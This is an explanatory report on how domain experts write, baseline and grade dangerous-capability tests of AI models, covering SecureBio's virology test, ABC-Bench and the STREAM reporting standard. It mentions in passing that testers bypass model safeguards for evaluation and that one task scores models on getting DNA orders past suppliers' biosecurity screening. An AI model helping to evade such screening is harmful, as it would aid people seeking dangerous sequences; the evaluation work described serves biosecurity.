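# Recruiting domain experts to write, baseline and grade dangerous-capability tests of AI

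## What domain experts do in a dangerous-capability test

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish part of the results in a model report, which some call a system card. Government institutes and independent groups also run them. Many of these tests depend on domain experts, people with advanced training or professional experience in the field the test covers, such as virology, chemistry or writing software exploits.

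Testers can't stage the harmful act itself to see whether a model would help, so they start from a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, by what route, and where AI would make the difference. They then test one skill needed for that route. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example. A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make a dangerous pathogen but lacks the specialised laboratory technique. A model that gave the group doctoral-level advice on technique would be a concern, so the test consists of questions about technique.

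Such question sets measure the model alone. Governments and developers usually want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search. In an uplift study, one group works with the model and another with only the internet, on the same task and for the same time. The uplift is the difference between their average results. In *Long-Form Tasks*, a methods paper from the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call this design the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but slow and expensive. This makes question sets and written tasks appealing, because testers can rerun them on every new model.

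### The jobs

Domain experts first decide what is worth testing, which requires knowing where real projects in the field fail. Task authors then write the items, each with either an answer key, which lists the correct answers, or a rubric, which gives written criteria for earning credit on an open-ended answer. Reviewers check the items for errors and for correct answers that the author missed. Baseliners attempt the same tasks as the model so that its score can be compared with theirs. The scores or completion times of a stated sample of baseliners make up the expert baseline. Graders score the answers that can't be marked against a key. Testers often use a model grader for this, an AI model that scores answers in place of a person, and ask experts to check a sample of its scores.

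One person can do several of these jobs, though some combinations spoil the result. A task author who grades replies to her own question may read her own solution into a vague answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on expert panels from the company Forum AI, describes having senior practitioners help to work out the standards and a largely different pool of experts apply them. Using only a few experts is also a weakness. Pencharz and colleagues had a handful of experts draw the line between workable and unworkable plans, and concede that they would have preferred the consensus of a larger group.

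### Why the work needs experts

Much of what makes laboratory work succeed is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, which describes how the non-profit built its Virology Capabilities Test, reports that such knowledge is found in lab meetings and hallway conversations. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes it from the formal knowledge that a person needs to plan an experiment. Under the working definition in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an outsider could answer a tacit-knowledge question only by tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers or by knowing people in the field, and a troubleshooting question only by having tried the protocol himself.

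Experts can also supply material that a model has not already read, which matters because a question whose answer is in a textbook tests recall of the textbook. For one test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out protocols they had used in their own laboratories, and to change at least several steps in any protocol that came from a publication. It then asked them to add a realistic mistake and describe the failed result.

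Some tasks have no single correct answer. Pencharz and colleagues asked models for instructions to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new trait spread to other plants. There are many ways to do this, and a biologist would choose among them based on experience, cost and equipment. Their rubric runs from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something fundamental and would fail in the lab. Only someone who has done this kind of work can judge whether an omission would make a plan fail or is just a minor flaw.

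Expert judgement has limits. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held that expert intuition is valid when the field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Laboratory troubleshooting meets these conditions well, because troubleshooters can repeat the assay and see whether it works. But hardly anyone who grades a plan for a mass-casualty attack has seen such a plan carried out, so even an experienced grader's confidence deserves less weight there.

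### One item from draft to threshold

An invented example, numbers included, shows the stages. A biochemist writes an item about the Bradford assay, a routine protein measurement in which a dye turns blue as it binds to protein and a machine measures the depth of the colour. In the item, a researcher puts the same sample into all twelve columns of a plastic plate. She adds the dye one column at a time, reads the plate as soon as she has filled the last column, and finds that the readings fall steadily from left to right. Test-takers must explain what went wrong and what she should change. The biochemist's answer is that the colour needs several minutes to develop and the left-hand columns had longer to develop, so the researcher should let the plate stand for ten minutes before reading it.

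Two reviewers now receive the question without the author's name or answer. One gives the expected answer. The other suggests that the dye had settled in its trough, so the later columns got a weaker solution, which would explain the pattern equally well. To rule this out, the author adds to the question that the researcher rocked the trough before filling each column. If the reviewers had still disagreed, the organisers could have dropped the item, as the test-makers do in one of the example passages by McCaslin and colleagues.

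Next, the organisers check that the answer can't easily be found online. They give three people with degrees in other subjects an hour each and a browser. They have to block AI assistants in that browser, or the check will test another model instead of web search. None of the three finds the answer, so the organisers keep the item. They drop the biochemist's other draft, about detergent in the sample, because the assay kit's manual warns about detergents.

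Ten baseliners who measure protein in their own work then attempt the item, and four get it right. If the baseliners had thirty minutes and no internet while the model could search freely, the comparison would favour the model, and McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose any such difference in conditions.

The testers give the model the item several times, since its answers vary from run to run. On a hazardous topic, they would also have to switch off or bypass the model's safeguards, because a refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly.

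Grading is difficult even in this example. The rubric gives one point for naming the cause and one for a remedy that lets the colour develop in every well before the reading. In one run, the model names the cause but proposes filling a second plate from right to left and averaging the two, which would cancel most of the error. A model grader that sticks to the rubric withholds the second point, a human grader who knows the assay may award it, and a stricter colleague may object that the colour does not develop at an even rate. Inter-grader agreement is how closely independent graders score the same answers. Testers usually report it as a coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa, that allows for agreement by chance. Acceptable answers outside the rubric are a known problem among makers of protocol tests. *LabCompiler* (2026), which presents a system for finding and repairing faulty laboratory protocols,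 pairs each faulty protocol with an expert-validated correction but warns that the correction is not the only acceptable wording.

No single item settles the result of a test. Suppose the full test has 100 items, the baseliners average 42 and the model scores 55. What happens next depends on the threshold, which is the level of capability at which a developer's or government's policy requires safeguards or other action. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether they chose those scores before they ran the test. A test is seldom equally good at ruling a capability in and ruling it out. Answering questions about an assay is easier than running one, so a very low score is good evidence that the model lacks the skill, while a high score mostly means that harder tests are needed. Crossing a threshold can have large consequences.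 According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when the company judged that its newest model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it tightened isolation, encrypted the saved copies of the model and extended its monitoring.

The Bradford item is safe to print, but many real items are not, because they carry an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A reader can learn something from a precise question about a pathogen even without the answer. Test-makers therefore keep the dangerous items private or use harmless stand-ins that call for similar skills, such as the petunia. Meta sorts its chemical and biological tests into public ones, private ones on skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, and private ones that map directly to harmful agents or to deliberate proxies for them. Every stand-in is somewhat less relevant than the item it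 replaces, since a model's skill with petunias is only indirect evidence about its skill with a virus.

### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" has no agreed meaning, and McCaslin and colleagues note that it could include expertise that has little to do with the threat. A doctoral student may have run the Bradford assay every week for two years and would probably do well on the invented test item. A working specialist has seen more kinds of failure. A top specialist may know one method better than anyone else but not have used a pipette in a decade. A team pools its members' knowledge, which is how laboratories solve such problems in practice.

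Published work draws on several of these groups. OpenAI recruited baseliners with a doctorate and more than a year of laboratory experience for one set of troubleshooting questions. *LabCompiler* describes two different groups as experts. The reviewers who audited part of its test set had doctorates and roughly three to five years in the laboratory. Those who selected its real-world cases had an average h-index of 27 (27 papers with at least 27 citations each), which is the record of an established scientist.

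The expert baseline also depends on the statistic chosen. OpenAI has used the median expert, the expert at the 80th percentile and a group consensus mark, depending on the test. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research with no connection to weapons, has at least two people attempt each task and takes the best attempt as its expert baseline, which is much harder to beat than an average. If one expert solves a pass-or-fail item with probability *p*, and experts fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* experts solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the invented average of 42%, the best of two attempts succeeds about 66% of the time and the best of five about 93%. Real experts share blind spots, so the true figures would be lower. Still, the model that scored 55 beats the average baseliner but loses to the best of two attempts, so whether it "beats experts"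 depends on which comparison is used.

### Who commissions the work

AI developers pay for much of this work and often hire outside experts to do it. OpenAI wrote long-form questions and rubrics on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a contractor it chose for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. SecureBio both supplied virology questions and assessed the same model for OpenAI as an outside evaluator. METR, another non-profit evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI had retrained the model to simulate misuse.

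Governments have their own institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, publishes shared guidance on measurement. Its *Best Practice* deals with existing automated tests. It leaves out how to build a test, how to assess a model where that takes domain expertise, and how to run an uplift study, which are the parts of the work that most need domain experts.

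Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a company cannot credibly evaluate its own product and that regulators rarely know enough to design the criteria. Forum AI develops the kind of expert panels they recommend, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the difficulty is real, because those with the strongest reason to commission a test often have the most to lose from its result. When a developer and an outside group build a test together, McCaslin and colleagues ask only that the developer disclose exactly which part it did.

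## Question sets written and answered by domain experts

AI developers rely heavily on question sets when they judge biological risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the model reports of eight companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three sets that came up most often. SecureBio published the test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit.

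The test has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each question describes an experiment in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Test-takers can answer in their own words or choose from a list.

### How SecureBio wrote the virology test

SecureBio wanted authors with at least one year of graduate-level research in virology, and the authors it found averaged just under six years. It recruited many of them by email, although a cold email leaves little room to explain an unusual project. It recruited more by talking with dozens of virologists at the American Society of Virology's 43rd annual meeting.

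Sixty-eight experts submitted over 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. People from outside the field then tried the questions with web search, and SecureBio dropped any that these people could answer. Fewer than two-thirds of the submitted questions remained.

Sixty-eight people submitted questions, but AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an article by members of the team behind the test, credits 57 virologists with co-developing it. The article doesn't define its 57, but they may be the people who had at least one question kept. The average author submitted seven or eight questions, and more than a third of all questions were cut, so some authors could easily have lost all of theirs.

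The questions cover laboratory virology methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, along with closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Every technique in the test is standard and used daily for beneficial work, so a high score shows skill at troubleshooting ordinary virology. SecureBio says that troubleshooting advice works equally well for the more worrying methods. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because it has no questions on the excluded material.

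### The matched baseline

SecureBio asked each baseliner to name their areas of expertise and gave them only questions from those areas. A virologist who took the whole test would face many questions about methods she has never used, so her low score would be a poor measure of her skill. According to AI Frontiers, the baseliners had no part in writing or reviewing the questions they answered. They could use the internet. About three dozen people took part, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026, and they averaged 22.1%.

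The newspaper calls them leading experts, which may overstate their expertise. If the baseliners came from the same pool as the authors, a typical one had about six years of research experience, roughly as much as someone who has recently finished a doctorate.

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the original comparison, scored 43.8% on the full test. The virologists averaged 22.1%, but on different selections of questions, so the difference between the two scores is only a rough guide. When o3 was compared with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, it scored higher than 94% of them.

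In a group of 36, that means 34 people. AI Frontiers places o3 at the 95th percentile, a difference of less than one person. Each virologist's score is also uncertain, because each answered only part of the test. Someone with a true success rate of 30% who answers 20 questions will often score ten percentage points higher or lower by luck. In an extreme case, the only expert whom a new OpenAI model failed to beat on one of SecureBio's later tests had answered just two questions.

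Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, over a year before the test came out, was the first model to beat the median virologist baseliner. Scores have kept rising since. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the successor, which OpenAI released to selected organisations that June.

| Model | Date of result | Score | Virologists beaten | Source |
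|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | April 2025 | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | all | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | all | SecureBio |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to outscore every virologist in the sample, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hindustan Times reports higher scores, from 55% to 61%, for the latest models as of May 2026. A month earlier, SecureBio had said that a score of 52.0% was higher than that of any leading model it had tested, so the newspaper's figures probably come from another tester or from different settings. SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard through the same pipeline with the same configuration to avoid such mismatches.

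### Why the virologists scored so low

The scoring rule may partly explain why experts averaged only 22% on questions about their own specialities. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, a test-taker must select all the correct answers from a list. Suppose a question has five true-or-false statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If her errors are independent, she gets the whole question right 0.74⁵ of the time, or 22%. Under the same assumption, a model that is right about 85% of statements, only 11 percentage points more, scores 0.85⁵, or 44%, which is double the virologist's score. Blind guessing would earn about 3%, so 22% still reflects knowledge.

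The selection of questions also lowered scores. The authors wrote about problems they expected people to fail without experienced guidance. The search filter then removed questions that a web search could solve, so internet access helped the baseliners less than it would at work.

The virologists' effort is harder to assess because SecureBio's article does not report how long they spent on each question or what they were paid. A busy researcher who gives a hard question five minutes will score below her ability, even if the question matches her speciality. Careless answers would lower the virologists' average and exaggerate o3's lead. Low effort can't have been universal, though, since a couple of virologists outscored o3 on their own questions.

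SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key records a consensus between the question's author and its reviewers on the right way to solve the problem. A single virologist often failed to reach the agreed answer, and the models reached it more often. SecureBio attributes this to the models' training text, which contains advice from hundreds of specialists scattered across papers, online forums and patents. The article's writer, a virologist, recalls handling failed experiments during a doctorate in much the same way, by taking pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues with two to twenty years' practice in the technique.

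This explanation suggests comparing the model with a group. If five of the invented virologists voted on each of the five statements, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 89% of the time. The group would then score about 54% on the test, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's result. That score would fall to about 45% if each question had four statements and individuals still averaged 22%. Real colleagues share training and blind spots, so they would gain less from voting. Even so, a group of ordinary specialists might match a model that beats each of them alone. Hindustan Times likens the latest scores to those of teams of top virologists, but gives no details of how the teams performed.

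The matched baseline therefore supports the specific claim that, on a practical virology question, a leading model is more likely than one specialist to give the answer that several specialists would agree on. This is still serious for biosecurity, because someone working alone on a harmful project would have no colleagues to ask.

A common objection is that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio accepts this in part, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a novice to the point where a specialist's help becomes necessary. The test can't settle the disagreement because it supplies the question, whereas a novice at the bench would first have to notice that something had failed and work out which details mattered. The test also covers only single-turn conversations, which Cai, a member of SecureBio's team, names as a limitation in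 the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. When a real colleague's first suggestion fails, the researcher comes back with a new picture.

Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally don't measure somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by repeating a procedure. They suspect that sceptics overrate it as an obstacle, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They think that when AI beats experts on the virology test, it becomes more credible that AI could help amateurs, but that testing this properly would take laboratory trials.

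After the test, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether they used AI models in their work, and all of them said no. The 22.1% baseline is therefore probably close to what virologists could do with ordinary web search. Participants who don't use AI at work will be hard to find again, so anyone collecting a new baseline would have to find out how much the participants depend on it and decide whether to allow it during the test.

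### Older and newer question sets

The virology test followed several sets that relied less on experts. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models, a technique known as unlearning. Ho and Berg find many of its questions closer to a science quiz than to laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers, human experts averaged 60% on WMDP and OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was designed, like the virology test, to be hard to answer by web search.

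FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, made LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful research assistants. For the ProtocolQA part, FutureHouse put errors into published protocols and asked what was wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that such artificial errors resemble the ones that happen in laboratories, and add that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Experts averaged 79% on ProtocolQA and o3 scored 78%. On BioLP-bench, a harder set of questions about laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38% and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 34%.

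The human averages on these four biological tests range from 22% to 79%, and differences in expertise probably don't explain most of that spread. The tests also differ in where the questions came from, how the makers filtered them and how many options a test-taker must get right. Reaching the expert average therefore means something different on each test. A model that matches the human average on ProtocolQA can find errors planted in a published text, while one that matched it on the virology test would be able to troubleshoot problems that researchers had met in their own work.

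By June 2025, models had come close to the maximum score on WMDP and LAB-Bench, and the non-profit SecureBio had begun to build harder or more narrowly focused question sets. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three that SecureBio keeps private. One, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. Another, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers a few groups of viruses that a panel considered especially worrying if misused. For both tests, experts decided what to cover before anyone wrote a question, so the content depends less on which problems individual question writers happened to remember.

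World Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. Its rubrics list what an answer must and must not contain. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, so the test still distinguishes between models.

The human comparison on these newer sets can no longer measure improvement. Earlier OpenAI models had already outscored every expert on all three sets, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did the same, except for the person who answered two questions of World Class Bio. Once a model has beaten everyone in the sample, its percentile stays at 100 however much it improves. Adding baseliners would help only if some were much better than those already tested. On World Class Bio, even a famous biologist may fail a question from someone else's niche, so a low expert average mostly confirms that the knowledge is rare.

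Refusals also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's Opus 4 declined to answer over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. In such cases, SecureBio reports a refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the refused questions. Because the model's refusals determine which questions are scored, those left may be unusually easy or unusually harmless. This makes the score unreliable, as it would be for a human who answered so little of the test.

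### When the answer key is wrong

All these comparisons depend on correct answer keys. The best-known evidence about wrong ones comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test with no direct connection to weapons. It gathered expert questions from a very large group of contributors across many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised the project, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

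FutureHouse tried its own agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found some of the official answers puzzling. It then checked all 321 text-only questions in those subjects. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), an agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also took part in the evaluation. About half of the official answers had support in the literature, and another fifth depended on interpretation. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted the remaining 29%, with a stated margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

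The organisers had accepted questions only if leading models failed them, and FutureHouse blamed this incentive for the errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but give the official answer to only 5% of the faulty ones. Out of every 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and about 48 faulty ones would survive, so the share with wrong keys would rise from 5% to 20%. This share grows as models improve. If they answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, half of the surviving questions would have wrong keys.

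Expert review could have caught many of the errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

In September 2025, Scale AI revised the exam's paper and reported its own check, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers in a subset of health-related subjects. That share rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore seems to come from how much disagreement is required to count an answer as wrong. Even at 18%, a difference of a few points between two models could come entirely from disputed questions.

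An official answer can be hard to judge even when the facts are simple. In the online discussion of the audit, one reader objected to a question about the diet of snakeflies, a small order of insects, saying that nobody had ever found one in New Zealand. Another reader, citing an insect encyclopaedia, wrote that people introduced snakeflies there around 1900 but the insects never became established.

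*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later project by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked and revised the exam's questions and answers. Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the items whose wording or official answer had been faulty. The project also found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the items, so confidence may help test-makers choose which official answers to recheck. It should not decide whether an answer is correct, because models may have learned the same mistake from the same papers. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, so it has an interest in how they score on such tests.

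SecureBio had the same problem on a smaller scale. In its evaluations, AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key in a few cases, and SecureBio asked how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Its review was more thorough than the exam's, since other experts checked and edited every question. But the web-search filter can also increase the share of questions with wrong keys. If a key is wrong, a non-expert who finds the true answer online is marked incorrect, and the question then looks suitably difficult.

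Wrong answer keys can't account for much of the virologists' low average. Even if a quarter of the keys were wrong, which would match the higher figure for Humanity's Last Exam, someone who knew every true answer would still score about 75%. Wrong keys matter more for the newest models, whose scores are approaching the limit those keys set. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. Only SecureBio and others with access to the questions can audit the three newer tests that SecureBio keeps private. More reviewers would help to find mistakes in the keys, but when several specialists and several models still disagree, someone may have to run the experiment to find the answer.

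## Expert baselines on computer-based biology tasks, and how to report them

Answer keys cause less trouble when the task is to make something that software can check. A program can test a DNA design against its specification, so specialists don't have to say which answer they prefer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark of three such tasks. The team came from SecureBio and Active Site, a research organisation also based in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

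In Fragment Design, the test-taker designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, the test-taker tries to get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers run for dangerous sequences. In Liquid Handling Robot, the test-taker programs a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible route to a hazardous sequence. The models work as agents, so they can run code and use software tools before they submit an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have included these tasks in their model reports.

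### Five hours and $200 a task

Liu and colleagues wanted baseliners who could do the biology and write the code. They recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. Each also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of Python programming. The researchers checked the recruits' résumés.

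The baseliners had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They could use the internet but not AI. To enforce this, the researchers used the screenshot feature of the freelance marketplace Upwork and compared submissions by hand with AI-written answers. A baseliner could still have used AI on a second computer and reworded its answer, but cheating would have raised the experts' scores, so it can't explain why they were so low.

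The baseliners spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks. The researchers scored 34 submissions and excluded two incomplete ones, so the average submission took about five hours, which was the time limit. Pay therefore came to roughly $40 an hour, and many baseliners probably stopped because they ran out of time.

### How big the gap is

Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each requirement a submission meets. Each of the eight models attempted each task ten times.

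| Task | Experts | Experts' mean (± standard error) | Rough 95% interval | Range of model means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.57 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary from one sample of experts to another. The rough intervals in the table extend two standard errors on either side of the mean. For samples this small, a more careful calculation uses about 2.2 or 2.3 standard errors, which would put the bottom of the robot interval just below zero, an impossible score.

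Every model's mean is above the experts' interval, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to luck in which experts signed up. Claude Sonnet 4's result on the robot task is the least certain, because its mean of 0.51 has a standard error of 0.14. It leads the experts by 0.31, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.14² + 0.09²), or about 0.17. The lead is therefore less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

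Refusals also limit the comparison. Three models refused every attempt at Screening Evasion and a fourth refused at least 90%, so the range in the table covers only the other four. The three that gave no answers can't have outperformed the median expert on that task, although Liu and colleagues write that all the models they tested did so on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design comes from the 42% of samples it did not refuse.

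### Percentiles among a dozen people

Liu and colleagues also rank each model among the 12 experts, so each expert a model beats adds about eight points to its percentile. On Fragment Design, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and ranked at the 58th percentile, while Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and ranked at the 92nd. Kimi K2.5 beat seven experts and Qwen3.5 beat 11, so four experts must have scored almost exactly 0.75. As a result, a difference of 0.01 in score became a difference of 34 percentile points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 but also ranked at the 92nd percentile, because one expert had a perfect score too.

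The experts' individual scores can be roughly estimated from these ranks. Twelve experts with a mean of 0.33 have a total of about four points. One scored 1.00 and four scored about 0.75, which adds up to about four, so the other seven must have scored close to zero. If the scores were exactly 1.00, 0.75 and zero, the standard error would be 0.12, which matches the published figure.

The median expert on Fragment Design therefore scored about zero, and a model could beat that by getting almost anything right. But five of the 12 experts did well, so the mean of 0.33 describes neither group. Scores on Screening Evasion were similarly split. By the same arithmetic, the seven lowest of the 13 experts averaged no more than about 0.04.

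A percentile from a sample this small is also a poor guide to experts in general. If the 12 were a random sample of qualified biologists, a model that beat 11 of them might beat anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100% of all qualified biologists, at 95% confidence. On the robot task, Gemini 3.1 Pro got a perfect score and none of the nine experts did. But even if one in ten qualified biologists could get a perfect score, a random sample of nine would include none of them 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

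Two models rank at the 90th percentile in the robot results, but beating eight of nine people puts a model at the 89th. The 90th percentile fits beating nine out of ten, so the ranking may include a person whom the mean leaves out.

### Under-eliciting a human

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its instructions or giving it better tools. If testers under-elicit a model, its score understates its ability and it looks safer than it is. They can under-elicit people too. An expert who is tired, badly paid, unsure what the task requires or working with unfamiliar software will score below what she could do in her own job. McCaslin and colleagues point out that under-eliciting experts makes the model look more dangerous by comparison.

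Liu and colleagues suspect that their baseliners could have done better, mainly because every task was framed as a coding problem. This suits models, but a biologist would normally do Fragment Design with a dedicated design tool or by hand. Several baseliners made coding errors despite having two years of Python experience. The researchers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring, but not logic errors. On Fragment Design, the experts had to submit a working program while the models submitted the DNA pieces directly, so a biologist with a sound design could lose most of her marks because of a faulty program.

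If the seven experts who scored near zero were held back only by the programming, and would otherwise have scored 0.75 like four of their colleagues, the experts' mean would rise from 0.33 to 0.77 and four of the eight models would fall below it. The researchers also found errors of biological reasoning, so some of the seven certainly had other problems, and 0.77 is probably too high.

The baseliners also got no early feedback on how well they were doing, though the researchers could have given it when approving each task before the next one began. Liu and colleagues think that feedback would have led some baseliners to spend less time on background research and more on checking their work. A separate laboratory trial suggests how much checking can matter. An assistant ran robot programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real machine and gave the model any error messages until the program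 ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, a better success rate than in the simulated test, where the model did not always check its work thoroughly.

Baseliners' motivation also varied. The fee depended only on "reasonable effort", so those who had made a reasonable attempt earned nothing more by finding their last mistake. People who care about their reputation or enjoy the puzzle will keep going anyway, but others will stop, which lowers the experts' mean score.

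It is harder to say which way the choice of experts biased the result. Liu and colleagues tested biologists who can program, and acknowledge that other kinds of expert would score differently. Full-time bioinformaticians might have made fewer coding errors, while bench scientists who had never used Python might have failed completely. Testing more biologists who can program would make the estimate for that group more precise, but would not show how other experts would score.

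Some of the differences favoured the experts. Their instructions contained more biological and methodological hints than the models' final instructions, and they could search the web during Fragment Design, which the models could not. But the researchers had repeatedly revised the models' instructions to get the best performance, while the experts worked from an early version. The researchers also changed the robot task slightly after the experts had finished, and marked each group against its own instructions. The net effect of these differences is unclear, though the hints make the experts' low scores more surprising.

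Liu and colleagues conclude that future baseliners should use the tools and workflows of their normal practice, even when these differ from the models'. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, instead recommends giving both the same instructions, answer format and tools. Identical conditions make it easier to attribute a difference in scores to a difference in ability. But testing whether a model can replace a hired specialist requires the specialist's best work, which she would not produce in an unfamiliar format. For a dangerous-capability test, comparing the model with the specialist's best work is usually more useful. A study could run both versions, but it would need to recruit twice as many experts or have half as many in each group.

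*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because it aims to compare AI with people in general. In biosecurity, such a sample could show how far a model exceeds an untrained person, but not whether it matches a specialist.

A weak baseline can still help to rule out a skill, because a model that scored below these baseliners would almost certainly score below experts with better tools and stronger incentives. However, none of the models that answered scored below the baseliners on any of the three tasks.

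### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers can find these problems because Liu and colleagues published the terms of their baseline. Companies often disclose less in their model reports. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists 28 criteria, which the team revised after comments from 23 outside experts. An assessor awards one point for each criterion a developer satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The points measure only disclosure, so a developer can earn full marks for a bad test by describing it completely.

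The information has to be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. If details are too hazardous to publish, the developer can instead show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

For a human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose three kinds of information:

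- how many people took part, their fields and qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and any likely bias, such as drawing everyone from one research group;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any important differences between their test and the model's;
- the time allowed and the time they used, the resources they had, what motivated them, and any signs of poor effort.

The example that accompanies these criteria uses invented figures. In it, 15 experts had eight hours for the whole test and earned $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. They averaged 62%, with an interval of about ten percentage points on either side. By comparison, ABC-Bench's baseliners earned $200 for up to five hours' work, with no bonus.

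McCaslin and colleagues say test-makers should ideally calculate in advance how many baseliners they need. The experts' scores on Fragment Design varied so much that an interval of ten points on either side would have required about 70 people instead of 12. At $200 each, 70 people would have cost about $14,000, though finding that many who met the requirements would probably have been harder than paying them.

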